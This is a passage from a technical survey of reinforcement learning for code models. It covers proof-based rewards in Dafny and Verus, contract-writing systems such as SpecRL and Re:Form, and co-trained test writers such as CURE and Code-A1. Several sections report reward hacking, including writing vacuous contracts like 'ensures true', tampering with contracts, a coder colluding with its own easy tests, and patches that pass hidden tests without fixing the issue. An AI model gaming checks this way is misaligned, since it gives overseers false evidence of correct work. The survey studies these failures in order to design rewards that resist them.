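
The model mostly learned to write acceptable Dafny. The share of validation attempts with formatting errors fell from about 70% to 1–2%, and the share that compiled rose from about 5% to 67%. Only about 10% of attempts ended in a proof. The model, training software, reward and number of attempts all changed between the second and third runs, so the improvement can't be attributed to the error messages alone.

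### Credit for parts of a proof

Tan's 0.1 rewarded compiling, which has little to do with proving. In their work on verifier-grounded training, Ma and colleagues instead give credit for individual proof obligations. They sort obligations into five categories: postconditions, preconditions of called functions, safety (such as staying within an array), loop invariants and termination. If a task has $N_c$ obligations in category $c$ and the verifier reports $e_c$ failures, the program's score is

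$$\Omega=\frac{\sum_c w_c r_c}{\sum_c w_c},\qquad r_c=\frac{\max(0,\,N_c-e_c)}{N_c},$$

summed over the categories that the task contains. When the model writes both code and proof, the weight $w_c$ is 1 for postconditions, 0.5 for preconditions and safety, and 0.25 for the rest. Suppose a task has three postconditions and two safety obligations, and a program fails one postcondition. Then Ω = (2/3 + 0.5)/1.5, or about 0.78.

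The task fixes each $N_c$ before the model starts. If the count depended on the submitted program, the model could add the invariant `true`, which always holds, and get credit for proving it.

An audit then looks for tampering, and its result outweighs the verifier's:

| Submission | Score |
|---|---|
| Proved, with the contract intact | 2 to 3 |
| Honest partial proof | 0 to 1 |
| Contract altered | −1 to 0 |
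| Nothing submitted | −1.5 |
| An obligation assumed instead of proved | −2 or lower |

The model has up to 20 turns to run the verifier, read its messages and revise, and its best submission counts. A second model, trained only to write annotations and then frozen, also tries to complete the proof of each submission. Ma and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.6 model this way on DafnyBench, a collection of human-written Dafny programs, and compared several training signals on held-out tasks:

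| Training signal | Proved, annotations only | Proved, code and annotations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.4% | 66.1% |
| Imitating reference proofs | 60.9% | 53.2% |
| Pass or fail | 75.2% | 71.0% |
| Proof obligations with audit | 76.7% | 93.5% |

Partial credit made almost no difference when the code was provided, but it added 22.5 points when the model had to write both. Ma and colleagues explain that counting obligations makes it possible to rank the attempts in a group even when all of them fail. The pass/fail version also gave a tampered contract the same 0 as a failed attempt that left the contract alone, so the graded penalties may account for some of the gap. Removing the frozen helper lowered the model's score by 4.8 points, to 88.7%.

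Partial credit did much less for Li and colleagues, perhaps because they counted unit tests passed rather than obligations proved for every input.

The audit keeps the model from changing the given contract, but it can't check whether the contract captures the task. In a relevant experiment, Ma and colleagues used SWE-Proof, which pairs each of 500 real issues from Python projects with a small formal model of the behaviour that a fix should produce. After training, the 35B model could write and prove the formal program for every held-out issue, up from 56.3%. When it also had to repair the actual repository, it proved 88.1% of the formal programs, but only 72.5% of its patches passed the project's hidden tests.

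Training raised the share of working patches from 59.6%, but that experiment also rewarded passing the hidden tests, so the gain can't be attributed to proof alone. In a run without the frozen helper, the share of proved programs rose from 84.4% to 89.9%, but the share of working patches showed no statistically detectable trend.

### Self-play with a verifier as referee

Few human-written contracts exist, and filtering leaves even fewer. In self-play, a model generates its own problems instead. *Propose, Solve, Verify* (Wilf, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025) does this with Verus. A proposer writes contracts, a solver attempts each one ten times, and Verus checks whether each attempt succeeds. The proposer then receives example contracts labelled by the solver's success rate, from "easy" (at least 80%) to "impossible" (0%), and writes new ones at a requested difficulty.

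They chose not to use GRPO because Verus can fail to prove a correct program, and GRPO would give that program a negative advantage. Instead they fine-tuned the solver only on proved solutions, keeping at most one per problem. This discards some correct programs but never penalizes them. Tan's and Ma's models did improve under GRPO, so penalizing some correct programs may do little harm. Also, when the task includes writing the proof, a program without one is incomplete even if its code is correct.

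A 3-billion-parameter model was trained starting from 274 problems translated from Dafny, then tested on verified versions of two standard benchmarks. The table shows the share of problems solved on the first attempt.

| Method | MBPP | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting only (AlphaVerus) | 6.5% | 7.2% |
| Fine-tuning on the starting problems | 11.0% | 11.0% |
| Self-play | 25.3% | 16.2% |
| Self-play, training on unverified solutions too | 11.3% | 7.8% |

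Without the verifier, self-play was no better than fine-tuning on the original problems, and on HumanEval it was worse. On the starting set, increasing the number of invented problems per round from 4,000 to 32,000 raised the share solved from 59.5% to 74.3%. Spreading a fixed number of problems over more rounds also helped. With 1,000 problems in total, five rounds gave 42.3% and a single round gave 21.0%.

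Wilf and colleagues call the signal non-exploitable, but a proof shows only that the code meets its contract, and the contract may be weak. Their filter checks that proposed contracts are well formed, but not that they are useful. In their example of a sorting task, the postcondition is that the output is sorted, so a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. Weak contracts matter less in self-play than they did for Tan, because an invented contract has no English description to match. A weak contract is just an easy problem, and the difficulty labels should keep the proposer from generating too many of them.

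However, difficulty is a crude guide to which problems a solver needs. *CompassPlay* (2026) rewards the proposer for problems that would move the solver's weights in a useful direction. For theorem proving, it measures how similar the update from a new problem would be to the update from a proof the solver has already found, then multiplies that similarity by a novelty score. The solver trains only on verified proofs of problems that it solves at most half the time.

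### What models can prove now

Larger models can already do much of this without special training. In Ma and colleagues' tests, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote and proved 97.6% of the held-out DafnyBench programs, compared with 93.5% for their trained 35B model. When the models only had to supply the annotations, Opus 4.7 proved 95.4% and the trained model 76.7%, so the smaller model's weakness is in writing proofs rather than code. Because Opus 4.7 succeeds on nearly every program, benchmarks like this one are probably too easy for training the strongest models.

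The work now extends to software that people use. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The proofs run to 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026). They cover 239 entry points and hold for inputs under 64 MB, within a formal model of a RISC-V processor running Linux (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points*, 2026).

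The contracts came from existing fuzz tests, which feed a program generated inputs and watch for crashes. A fuzz test is in effect a property-based test whose property is that nothing crashes. According to OpenNET's Russian news report *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the project automatically converted these tests into formal specifications, which Claude then proved for every input up to the size limit. In the process, Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing, which only samples inputs, had missed in heavily tested code, including a buffer overflow in the XML library libexpat.

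Not crashing is still a weak property, and programs B, C and D would all satisfy it. A stronger contract specifies what the output must be. OpenNET reports one such case, a proof that the Linux kernel's implementation of the zlib compression format follows the format's published standard. Ten agents also built and proved a zlib implementation from scratch in Lean, according to kirancodes.me's *log who watches the watchers*.

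Proofs also depend on the formal model of the machine and on any tools between the proof and the running program. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a machine-checked proof, produced by frontier models with expert guidance, about a complete Linux program in x86 machine code. Because the proof is about the machine code itself, it does not depend on the compiler being correct.

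As proofs become easier to produce, deciding what to prove becomes the hard part. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), who work at a verification company, argue in *The proof is in the spec* that the bottleneck has already moved to writing specifications and choosing the right models and assumptions. Tan's run with a 7B model hit the same bottleneck, and projects such as Re:Form and SpecRL now train models to write the contracts.

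## Training a model to write the checks

Re:Form and SpecRL train models to write contracts, and other projects train models to write unit tests. One reason is that a fixed set of checks becomes less useful as the code model improves. Suppose the checks for `dedupe` catch crashes and other crude bugs but miss program C, which sorts its output. Early in training, 60% of rollouts have crude bugs, 20% sort and 20% are correct. The checks reject the 60%, so the model learns to avoid those bugs. Later, 30% sort and 70% are correct, so every rollout passes, every GRPO advantage is zero, and nothing discourages the sorting.

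Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) note in *Code-A1* that even carefully built benchmarks usually have only three to five tests per problem, so this can happen early. A model trained to write checks can keep producing new ones aimed at the code model's current mistakes.

### Accepting correct programs and rejecting wrong ones

The model that writes the checks needs its own reward, which should favor checks that accept correct programs and reject wrong ones. If the reward covered only one of these goals, the model could satisfy it with a check that accepts every program or one that rejects every program.

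One way to combine them is to take the share of correct programs that a check accepts and subtract the share of wrong programs that it accepts. With the error rates defined earlier, this is

$$(1-\delta_{FN})-\delta_{FP}.$$

A check that accepts everything scores 1 − 1 = 0, one that rejects everything scores 0 − 0 = 0, and a perfect check scores 1. The expression is the numerator in the *Rate or Fate?* formula for the gap between the advantages of correct and wrong programs, so it measures something GRPO depends on.

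Another way to reward a check is to give it credit for rejecting wrong programs only if it accepts a correct one. A true property then gets its mutation score, while the false reversal rule for `dedupe` gets 0 because it rejects the correct program.

A model that sees only wrong programs while learning to write checks may also learn to assume that every program is wrong. In *Honesty Is a Race* (2026), the model reads a Python function and either gives an input meant to expose a bug or answers that the function is correct. Half of the 11,076 training prompts contain a correct function. Answering "correct" always earns a reward of 0.3, while an input that fails to expose a bug earns nothing, which discourages the model from guessing at bugs.

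### SpecRL: scoring contracts on impossible outputs

In *SpecRL*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models to write the missing contracts and loop invariants for existing Dafny programs. Tan's model exploited weak contracts that came with its tasks, but here the model could write weak contracts itself. A reward for proof alone would encourage postconditions such as `ensures true`, which holds for any program.

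SpecRL therefore also tests each contract on altered outputs, as LeetProof does. It prepares these outputs before training:

1. A language model proposes inputs for the program, normally five.
2. The system runs the program on each input and records the output.
3. The language model proposes wrong outputs, normally three for each input.

The programs are deterministic, so they can never produce the altered outputs. A contract's score is the share of these impossible input-output pairs that it rejects.

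Huang and colleagues illustrate this with `Max`, which returns the largest number in an array, or −1 if the array is empty. A weak contract requires a non-empty array and guarantees only that the result is at least as large as every element. A stronger contract allows empty arrays and also guarantees that the result for a non-empty array is one of its elements.

| Input | Real output | Altered output | Weak contract | Stronger contract |
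|---|---|---|---|---|
| [3, 1, 4, 1, 5] | 5 | 14 | accepts | rejects |
| [3, 1, 4, 1, 5] | 5 | 100 | accepts | rejects |
| [3, 1, 4, 1, 5] | 5 | 3 | rejects | rejects |
| [] | −1 | 99 | accepts | accepts |

The weak contract scores 1/4 and the stronger one 3/4. Adding a clause that requires −1 for an empty array would raise the score to 4/4. The last row shows why the model can't raise its score by narrowing the precondition, since a contract accepts any output for an input that its precondition excludes.

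The full reward has four stages. A model earns 0.05 for output that contains usable Dafny code, 0.15 more if the code compiles, 0.30 more if Dafny proves it, and then up to 0.50 more, depending on the share of impossible pairs rejected. If Dafny proves the code, the weak contract for `Max` earns a total of 0.625 and the stronger one earns 0.875.

These stages alone would give a proved `ensures true` a reward of 0.50, while a serious contract that the model couldn't prove would receive only 0.20. Huang and colleagues therefore give zero to vacuous contracts such as `ensures true` and `requires false`, and to any answer that changes the program or assumes what it should prove. The rule against vacuous contracts probably catches only obvious cases. A postcondition that `Max` returns at least −1 is almost as empty and rejects none of the four pairs, but it would still get 0.50.

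They trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and tested them on 232 contest-style programs averaging 227 lines. The table gives results for the 7B model with eight attempts per program. The results in the middle row come from training with a reward based on Re:Form's.

| Training | Programs proved | Impossible pairs rejected | Contract at least as strong as the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
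| Fine-tuning only | 11.2% | 21.4% | 6.5% |
| Re:Form-style reward | 14.2% | 20.0% | 7.8% |
| SpecRL | 16.8% | 27.0% | 9.1% |

The paper's headline gains of 50% and 26% are relative, and the model still failed to prove most programs. GPT-5.1 proved more programs (22.8%) but rejected slightly fewer impossible pairs (26.3%). The same process produced the pairs in this test and those used for SpecRL's reward, which favours SpecRL in the middle column. The last column doesn't depend on those pairs, and SpecRL leads there too. Huang and colleagues attribute the rise in proofs to Dafny's use of a called function's contract rather than its code, which means a weak contract can block the proof of everything that calls the function.

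An ablation with the 1.5B model tested rewards that covered only one goal. With the full reward, the model's contracts rejected 22.2% of impossible pairs on a single attempt. Removing the credit for rejection lowered this to 19.1%. Removing the proof stage raised it to 29.4%, but Dafny then proved fewer of the model's programs than before reinforcement learning, because the model had learned to write strict contracts that Dafny couldn't prove.

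Preparing 58,256 impossible pairs cost about $250 in model fees. Training the four models cost more, at about 3,160 GPU-hours, and scoring took almost half of each training step.

SpecRL scores a contract against the program supplied with it, not against the task. If that program were D, the model would get full marks for a contract that requires `dedupe` to remove only adjacent repeats. The supplied programs therefore have to be correct if the contracts will be used to check other code. Even with a correct program, if a task has several right answers, the ones the program doesn't return can be counted as impossible outputs, so the reward can favour contracts that are too strict.

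### Re:Form: matching a reference contract

In *Re:Form*, Yan, Che and colleagues (2025) first rewarded their model for writing contracts that compiled and that Dafny proved. The model learned to omit clauses it couldn't prove and write trivial ones instead. The share of programs proved rose while the quality of the contracts fell.

They then added a reward for contracts at least as strong as a reference, which Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written. Dafny tests this with two implications:

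$$\text{Pre}_{\text{ref}}\Rightarrow\text{Pre}_{\text{new}},\qquad \text{Pre}_{\text{ref}}\Rightarrow(\text{Post}_{\text{new}}\Rightarrow\text{Post}_{\text{ref}}).$$

The new contract must allow every input that the reference allows and guarantee at least as much on those inputs. On 300 programs assembled from several functions, reinforcement learning raised the share that a 14B model proved on the first attempt from 8.3% to 14.0%. The share of contracts at least as strong as the reference rose from 4.7% to 7.7%.

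This reward stops increasing once the model matches the reference, even if the reference is weak. Huang and colleagues give the example of `findItem`, which reports whether a list contains an item with a given name. The reference contract requires a match to exist when the result is true, but puts no condition on a false result. It rejects 2 of the 8 impossible pairs. The model trained with the Re:Form-style reward added a condition that the result must be true if the first item matches. That contract is stronger than the reference, so it gets the full reward, although it rejects only 5 of the 8 pairs. SpecRL's model wrote a contract that requires the result to be true exactly when the list contains a match, which rejects all 8.

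A model that explores can still find postconditions that aren't in the reference. Yan and colleagues sampled 128 contracts for each program, and for about 8% of programs at least one contained a new and meaningful postcondition. However, their reward is no higher for such a contract than for one that only matches the reference.

SpecRL's scoring should also work for properties of a single run, such as P1 and P2, since they too apply to an input and its output. Running a correct program on generated inputs could replace the proof. P3 compares two runs, so it would need altered pairs of outputs.

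### Learning to write input-output tests

The other systems write unit tests. *ATGEN* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5 models to write a single test after reading a problem and a buggy program. The model earns credit if a reference solution returns the test's expected output, and further credit if the buggy program fails the test.

When the writer catches a bug, ATGEN replaces it with a harder one. GPT-4o-mini attempts the problem repeatedly until one of its programs passes the writer's test but fails the human-written tests, and that program becomes the new target. The difficulty comes from filtering these attempts, since GPT-4o-mini isn't trained during the process. Asking it to plant subtle bugs worked less well. With planted bugs, 32.7% of tests were correct and caught the bug, compared with 36.2% with natural ones.

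The next table compares ATGEN's 7B model with other writers. The hardest third contains the bugs that untrained Qwen2.5-7B caught least often.

| Test writer | Correct expected output | Correct and catches the bug | The same, hardest third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | 26.6% | 14.4% | 7.6% |
| UTGen 7B, fine-tuned on example tests | 31.8% | 16.2% | 8.6% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 41.2% | 23.4% | 20.1% |
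| Reinforcement learning on fixed bugs | 71.6% | 34.0% | 18.4% |
| ATGEN | 74.4% | 37.0% | 21.1% |

Most of the improvement came from reinforcement learning, and the search for harder bugs added about three points. On the hardest third, ATGEN was only one point ahead of GPT-4-turbo.

Inputs that expose bugs are often edge cases, so their correct outputs are hard to predict. In one experiment, Li and colleagues gave credit for an input that exposed the bug even when the expected output was wrong. Under this scheme, 62.6% of inputs exposed the bug, but only 44.7% of expected outputs were correct. When they rewarded only tests that succeeded at both, the share of inputs that exposed the bug was 47.5%, and the share of correct outputs was 67.7%. About 30% of tests succeeded at both under either scheme. Writing a property would avoid this trade-off because it doesn't require predicting the output,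 so models that write properties may be easier to train.

Li and colleagues then used the tests to reward a 3B code model. It solved more problems on two benchmarks than the same model trained on tests from UTGen or from untrained Qwen2.5-7B. With tests from untrained Qwen2.5-7B, the code model's average reward levelled off at about 0.7. This reward averaged the pass rate with two formatting rewards, both at 1.0, so the pass rate must have been only about 0.1. Untrained Qwen2.5-7B gets nearly three out of four expected outputs wrong, so much of the low pass rate is probably due to tests rejecting correct code. The comparison shows that a better test-writing model provides a better reward, but it didn't include a code model trained on human-written tests.

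ATGEN rewards tests for being correct and for catching wrong programs from the start. *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds the second goal later. In the first stage, a test earns 1 if the reference solution returns the expected output and the test isn't copied from the problem's examples. Once about 75% of tests succeed, the second stage begins, and a test earns 1 only if it also catches a wrong program from the model's own recent attempts. A 1.5B model that started with the second reward earned almost nothing for a long time.

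The first stage alone produces sound tests that aren't very useful. Xu and colleagues had a 7B model write 16 programs for each contest problem in the TACO dataset. They used one public test per problem to choose among the programs, then added tests the model had written. After only the first stage, the added tests raised the share of problems solved from 35.8% to 36.7%. After both stages, they raised it from 36.3% to 39.4%.

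Two papers reward the rejection of wrong programs in other ways. *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026) has an adversary write variants of the model's own bug fix that behave differently from it. In one case, a test that checked only for the original error caught at most one of the eight variants and earned almost nothing. *MIST-RL* (2026) runs each new test only on mutants that earlier tests missed, so repeating an easy test earns nothing.

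Shi, Guo and colleagues (2026) based the reward in *CVeDRL* on branch coverage, the share of a program's branches that a test runs. When the reward was proportional to coverage, their model mostly wrote tests for ordinary inputs and neglected edge cases. They switched to a reward that rises steeply near full coverage, and the model then put more effort into hard-to-reach branches. Coverage is still an indirect measure, since a test can run a faulty line without exposing the fault.

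### Training the writer and the coder together

If the model that writes the checks has to keep up with the coder's mistakes, the two can be trained together, but they may then end up with useless checks. Wang, Yan and colleagues call one version of this self-collusion. If the same model writes the programs and the tests, and can see the program it is testing, it can gain more reward by passing easy tests than it loses by writing them.

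A shared misunderstanding, such as the belief that `dedupe` should sort, causes the same problem even when none of the tests are easy. Only something outside the pair, such as a reference solution, can correct it.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning*, used existing labelled tests to train a model to write new ones. In their system, CURE, one model writes 16 programs and 16 tests for each problem, and the system runs every program on every test. A program counts as correct if it passes all the labelled tests. A generated test that accepts every correct program receives a reward equal to the number of wrong programs it rejects. A test that rejects any correct program receives a penalty equal to the number of wrong programs it accepts.

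Suppose 6 of the 16 programs are correct. A test that accepts those 6 and rejects 7 of the 10 wrong ones earns 7. A test that expects a wrong answer, which 4 of the wrong programs also give, earns −4. A test that accepts every program or rejects every program earns 0. Wang, Yang and colleagues also tried a simpler reward of 1 for accepting all the correct programs. The resulting tests were more permissive, with wrong programs passing correct tests 42.2% of the time, compared with 36.5% under the full reward.

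In CURE the coder's own reward comes only from the labelled tests, so writing easy tests can't help it. Xu and colleagues use the same safeguard, and they too train a single model in both roles. Generated tests therefore never reward the coder directly, but the two skills can still help each other because they share the same weights. Xu and colleagues measured this on TACO with 1.5B models:

| Reinforcement learning on | Solved on the first attempt | Solved by choosing among 16 with the model's own tests |
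|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5.6% | 5.8% |
| Code only | 11.2% | 11.9% |
| Tests only | 7.9% | 15.4% |
| Both | 12.3% | 20.5% |

Adding test writing improved first attempts by only about one percentage point over training on code alone, but it made the model much better at choosing among its own programs. Training on code alone had barely improved that ability. When Xu and colleagues used the tests-only model to choose among the jointly trained model's programs, the result was 18.8%. The remaining difference from the jointly trained model's own selection suggests that a test writer benefits from training on a stronger coder's mistakes.

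Code-A1 trains one model to write code and another to write tests, keeping the roles separate to prevent collusion. It rewards the coder more when its programs pass the generated tests and the test writer more when they fail. The system checks each test against a reference solution, correcting any wrong expected output and discarding any input that crashes the reference. It also saves tests that the coder has failed and reuses them until the coder passes, which helps keep old bugs from returning. Wang, Yan and colleagues trained models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters this way, and their coders matched or beat the same models trained on human-written tests.

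The six main systems use different evidence to decide that a check is true and that it is strong:

| System | What it writes | Evidence that a check is true | Evidence that it is strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpecRL | contracts | proof about a given program | rejects altered outputs |
| Re:Form | contracts | proof about a given program | at least as strong as a reference contract |
| ATGEN | input-output tests | reference solution | catches GPT-4o-mini's bugs |
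| Two-stage method | input-output tests | reference solution | catches the model's own recent bugs |
| CURE | input-output tests | accepts programs that pass labelled tests | rejects the model's other programs |
| Code-A1 | input-output tests | reference solution | catches the opposing coder's bugs |

All of them need a program or a set of tests that is already trusted. But when a task has a reference solution, a training run can compare a candidate program's outputs with the reference's on generated inputs, and a model trained to write checks adds little beyond choosing better inputs. Such a model is more useful if it also works on tasks without a reference solution.

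CURE provides some evidence that learned checks can replace existing ones. Wang, Yang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-14B using only tests written by their trained 4B model, which writes them from the problem description alone. After 150 steps, the 14B model had improved about as much as it did with labelled tests. The 4B model had learned from labelled tests on 4,500 problems, so labels were still necessary, but only to train that model. Neither SpecRL nor Re:Form used its contracts to train a code model, so the evidence comes entirely from input-output tests.

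## How the signal compares with unit tests

Property tests could distinguish correct programs from wrong ones better than unit tests do and still make no difference to a model trained on them. The evidence on judging programs mostly favours adding properties, but evidence on training is much more limited. In the most careful training experiment so far, replacing a weak set of tests with a far larger one changed almost nothing.

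### Catching what unit tests miss

In *Can LLMs Test Their Own Code?*, Holloway, Wang and colleagues ran model-written property tests on programs that had passed their unit tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4 and GPT-5.1 wrote the programs for HumanEval and MBPP+, a version of MBPP with many more tests. Between 2.8% and 15.3% of these programs failed a property test. On MBPP+, 3.6% to 7.4% of the programs that also passed a private set of tests still failed one. Holloway and colleagues also had the models test one another's programs, and concluded that the rates don't come from models judging their own code differently.

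Some of these failures may come from false properties, but the abstract gives no figure for how many. It reports a manual audit in which 26% of the failures exposed bugs in the benchmarks' reference solutions. The property was right in those cases, so false properties can explain at most 74% of the failures, and presumably fewer, since some of the rest will be ordinary bugs. In the nearest comparable result, Maaz and colleagues judged 44% of sampled bug reports invalid, though those reports concerned widely used packages rather than newly written programs.

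Unit tests inherit such bugs when their expected answers come from running the reference. A property written from the task description doesn't.

*From Prompts to Properties* (2025) reports higher failure rates for two older models, StarCoder and CodeLlama. Between 18% and 23% of their solutions failed property tests outright, and another 30% to 32% satisfied the properties only partly. These figures include any solutions that unit tests would also have rejected, so they don't show how much unit tests miss. The properties left out 9% to 13% of the tasks' constraints.

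Unit tests catch some bugs that properties miss. *Understanding the Characteristics of LLM-Generated Property-Based Tests in Exploring Edge Cases* (2025) tried both on 16 HumanEval problems with known failures on HumanEval+. The tianpan.co blog post *Property-Based Testing for LLM Outputs* (2026) cites a study in which combining the two kinds of test raised the detection rate from 68.75% to 81.25%, which would be 11 and 13 problems out of 16. Both kinds missed a bug in a function that computes 2ⁿ modulo p. When n = 0 and p = 1, the correct answer is 0, because every whole number modulo 1 is 0, but a program that starts from 1 and doubles it n times returns 1. A random generator rarely produces that pair of inputs. The paper recommends running a property on at least 100 generated inputs and then adding five to ten ordinary examples.

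The same blog post cites a 2025 study in which the average property test caught about 50 times as many mutants as the average unit test. The ratio is less impressive than it sounds, because one property test may run on a hundred inputs and a unit test runs on one.

On any single input, comparing the output with a known correct answer checks at least as much as a property does. If a program returns the right list for both xs and xs + ys, it satisfies P1, P2 and P3 on those lists. So if a task has one right answer for each input and a correct reference solution, true properties can't reject any program that matches the reference on the same inputs. The advantage of properties is that they can check inputs for which nobody knows the answer.

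### How many wrong programs existing tests accept

In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) examined tests for coding agents, which work on whole software projects. The agent receives a project and an issue description, and hidden tests decide whether its patch earns the reward. Rajan asked a language model to write patches that would pass the tests without fixing the issue, then ran each patch and the reference fix to compare their behavior.

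When Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the patches, a patch that behaved differently from the reference passed the tests in 22.4% of 49 tasks from the benchmark SWE-bench Verified. With the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5, the rate was 57.8%. The rate depends on the model writing the patches as well as on the tests. It can also overstate the harm, because the two fixes may differ in ways that are irrelevant to the issue. With Sonnet 5.5, only 21.8% of the tasks had a patch that differed from the reference on an input the issue describes.

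Ordinary training data contains fewer wrong patches than one might expect from these attacks. Rajan also ran 873 test-passing patches from a public training set. Of these, 19.4% gave a different result from the reference on a case the issue describes, but a reviewing model labeled only 6.9% as wrong fixes. In a second training set, it labeled 5.4% as wrong. No person checked these labels, and a second model's review gave a figure somewhat higher than 6.9% for the first set.

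Tests for programming contests can be sparse too. About 40% of the problems in TACO have five tests or fewer. Ye, Liu and colleagues, in *Themis*, had language models write two pieces of code for each problem, one that checks whether an input is valid and one that generates inputs. A reference solution then supplied the expected outputs. Like a property-based test, this method has a precondition and an input generator, but it checks outputs against known answers instead of a property.

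When DeepSeek-R1 wrote the code, the generated tests caught 95.6% of a collection of wrong programs, compared with 89.3% for TACO's own tests. Ye and colleagues then cut the tests to about 20 per problem, keeping those that exposed errors, and the smaller set still caught 94.7%. They used one method to make both the wrong programs for choosing the tests and those for scoring them, so the smaller set might catch a smaller share of a trained model's mistakes.

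### Training on three tests or a hundred

Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, tested whether a weak reward produces a worse model, and registered the main analysis before collecting the data. Zhang used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on 250 MBPP tasks with two rewards. For the first, a program had to pass MBPP's original tests, about three per task, and for the second it had to pass the extra tests from MBPP+ instead, about 105 per task. Zhang did five runs with each reward, using the same tasks, random seeds, settings and 400 training steps.

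Both rewards used input-output tests. The experiment compares a few known answers with many, so it bears on properties only indirectly.

Before training, Zhang sampled 16 programs for each task from the untrained model and calculated what share of the programs that passed the original tests failed the extra ones. This audit took little compute, and its scores had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the share of rewarded programs that failed the extra tests during training. On the 77 tasks the audit had flagged, 45.9% of rewarded programs failed the extra tests, compared with 2.1% on the other 173.

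Over the whole run, about 15% of rewarded programs looked like false acceptances by this measure. Zhang audited all 2,821 and found that 47.6% were truly wrong, with a 95% interval of 36% to 61%. In the other cases, the extra tests had rejected correct code, used inputs that the task doesn't allow, required a particular convention, or run out of time or memory. So about 7% of rewarded programs were truly wrong. The 47.6% estimate depends on how strictly one separates bugs from faulty tests, and it fell from 68.8% as Zhang refined the rules.

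These errors barely affected the finished models. Zhang scored both sets of models with extra tests on 292 tasks not used in training. The models trained on the larger set of tests did better by 0.20 percentage points, with a 90% interval from −0.42 to 0.74. Zhang had decided in advance that a loss of less than 1.5 points would be acceptable. However, the original tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 points.

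The gap between the two rewards may be small partly because training with either one raised scores only slightly, by 2.3 to 2.9 points on held-out MBPP tasks and 1.6 to 1.7 on HumanEval+. A gap of 0.74 points, the top of the interval, would be at least a quarter of those gains.

The model also didn't learn to exploit false acceptances. Their share of rewarded programs stayed flat during training, and the untrained model already made many of the same mistakes. In the task that produced the most persistent errors, all 55 truly wrong programs differed from one another, so the model had not converged on a single trick.

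Two other small models, DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B and Llama-3.2-1B, gave broadly similar results. Zhang also trained both for 800 steps and again saw no growth in false acceptances, although the Llama runs were too noisy to rule out a modest rise. Nobody has repeated the experiment with much larger models or longer programs. Stronger tests are also useful outside training, because false acceptances limit best-of-n no matter how many samples one draws.

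### Random and persistent errors

Zhang's result seems to conflict with the earlier example, in which a planted fault reduced a model's accuracy to 0.6%. The difference probably comes from whether the model can learn to trigger the error.

If a faulty machine flips 15% of pass/fail results at random, the false-positive and false-negative rates are both 0.15, so the average reward gap between correct and wrong programs shrinks from 1 to 0.7. Training still favours correct programs, but less strongly.

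Models can tolerate many incorrect rewards. The survey by Gupta and Joshi includes a study in which Qwen2.5-7B improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark with the rewards reversed on 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% with no reversals. The tolerance varies, though, and Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of questions had reversed rewards. In another study, reversing 10% of individual rewards lowered performance by 3.0 to 4.7 points, while reversing all the rewards in up to 15% of groups lowered it by less than 2.

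A weak check is wrong in the same way every time, so more training doesn't average the error away. In the arithmetic experiments with planted faults, the damage depended on how much reward the trigger earned and how often the model produced it before training. Rewarding any answer containing "python" caused a collapse, while rewarding answers that opened with "Certainly" left accuracy stuck at 64.3%. A plateau also occurred on a logic benchmark with no planted fault. Its checker tested only the predicted labels, and after about 250 steps the reward kept rising while a stricter measure of success stopped improving.

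The false acceptances in MBPP are also persistent, but they are specific to particular tasks. An incorrect program that passes the three tests for one task is unlikely to help with the next, unlike the word "python", which a model can put in any answer. This may be why the weak tests did so little harm.

If so, properties built from a common template could be riskier than ordinary unit tests, because they leave the same gap on every task. For example, returning a plausible value of the right type helps on all of the type-based tests that Kadam used. Changing the random inputs between steps wouldn't help, because no input exposes a gap in the properties.

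### When better tests improved the model

Ye and colleagues found a larger benefit from better tests than Zhang did. They trained four versions of Qwen2.5-7B on TACO, once with the original tests and once with their generated ones. Averaged over LiveCodeBench, HumanEval+ and MBPP+, the generated tests gave scores 0.8 to 1.8 points higher. (The paper prints a larger gain for one model, but the scores in that row give 1.2 points.)

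Ye and colleagues also tried KodCode, a synthetic dataset, but the reward quickly approached 1, which gave GRPO little training signal. The average score fell from 57.2 before training to 56.7 after. Removing easy problems and those with too few tests gave 57.7, and adding generated tests to the filtered problems gave 58.8. They report one score per setting, with no measure of variation between runs, so a gain of about a point may be partly noise.

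Correcting false rejections had a clearer effect. In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) audited SWE-Gym, a collection of tasks based on GitHub issues. (This is not the Zhang who ran the MBPP experiment.) Two language models looked for test assertions that require something the issue never asks for. Coding agents then wrote alternative fixes that followed the issue but differed from the reference fix in that detail, and ran the tests on them. The tests rejected a reasonable fix in 55% of the 2,001 tasks judged.

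One of these tasks, from the Python data analysis library pandas, was to add a warning that a feature is being phased out. The issue didn't specify the wording, but the hidden test required the exact text from the original fix. In one group of eight rollouts, every program added a warning, but four failed only because of their wording. The two that reproduced the expected sentence earned the reward, so GRPO rewarded the model for guessing that sentence.

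Dropping the tasks that a model never solves hardly affects GRPO, because every rollout on them gets the same zero reward. In the training sample, 74% of these tasks had a test that rejected correct fixes. But the flawed tasks that affect training are those that the model sometimes solves, and a filter based on pass rates keeps them.

To measure the effect, the researchers trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model on sets of 512 tasks, with three runs per set. The table shows the average share of held-out tasks the model solved in one attempt on two benchmarks.

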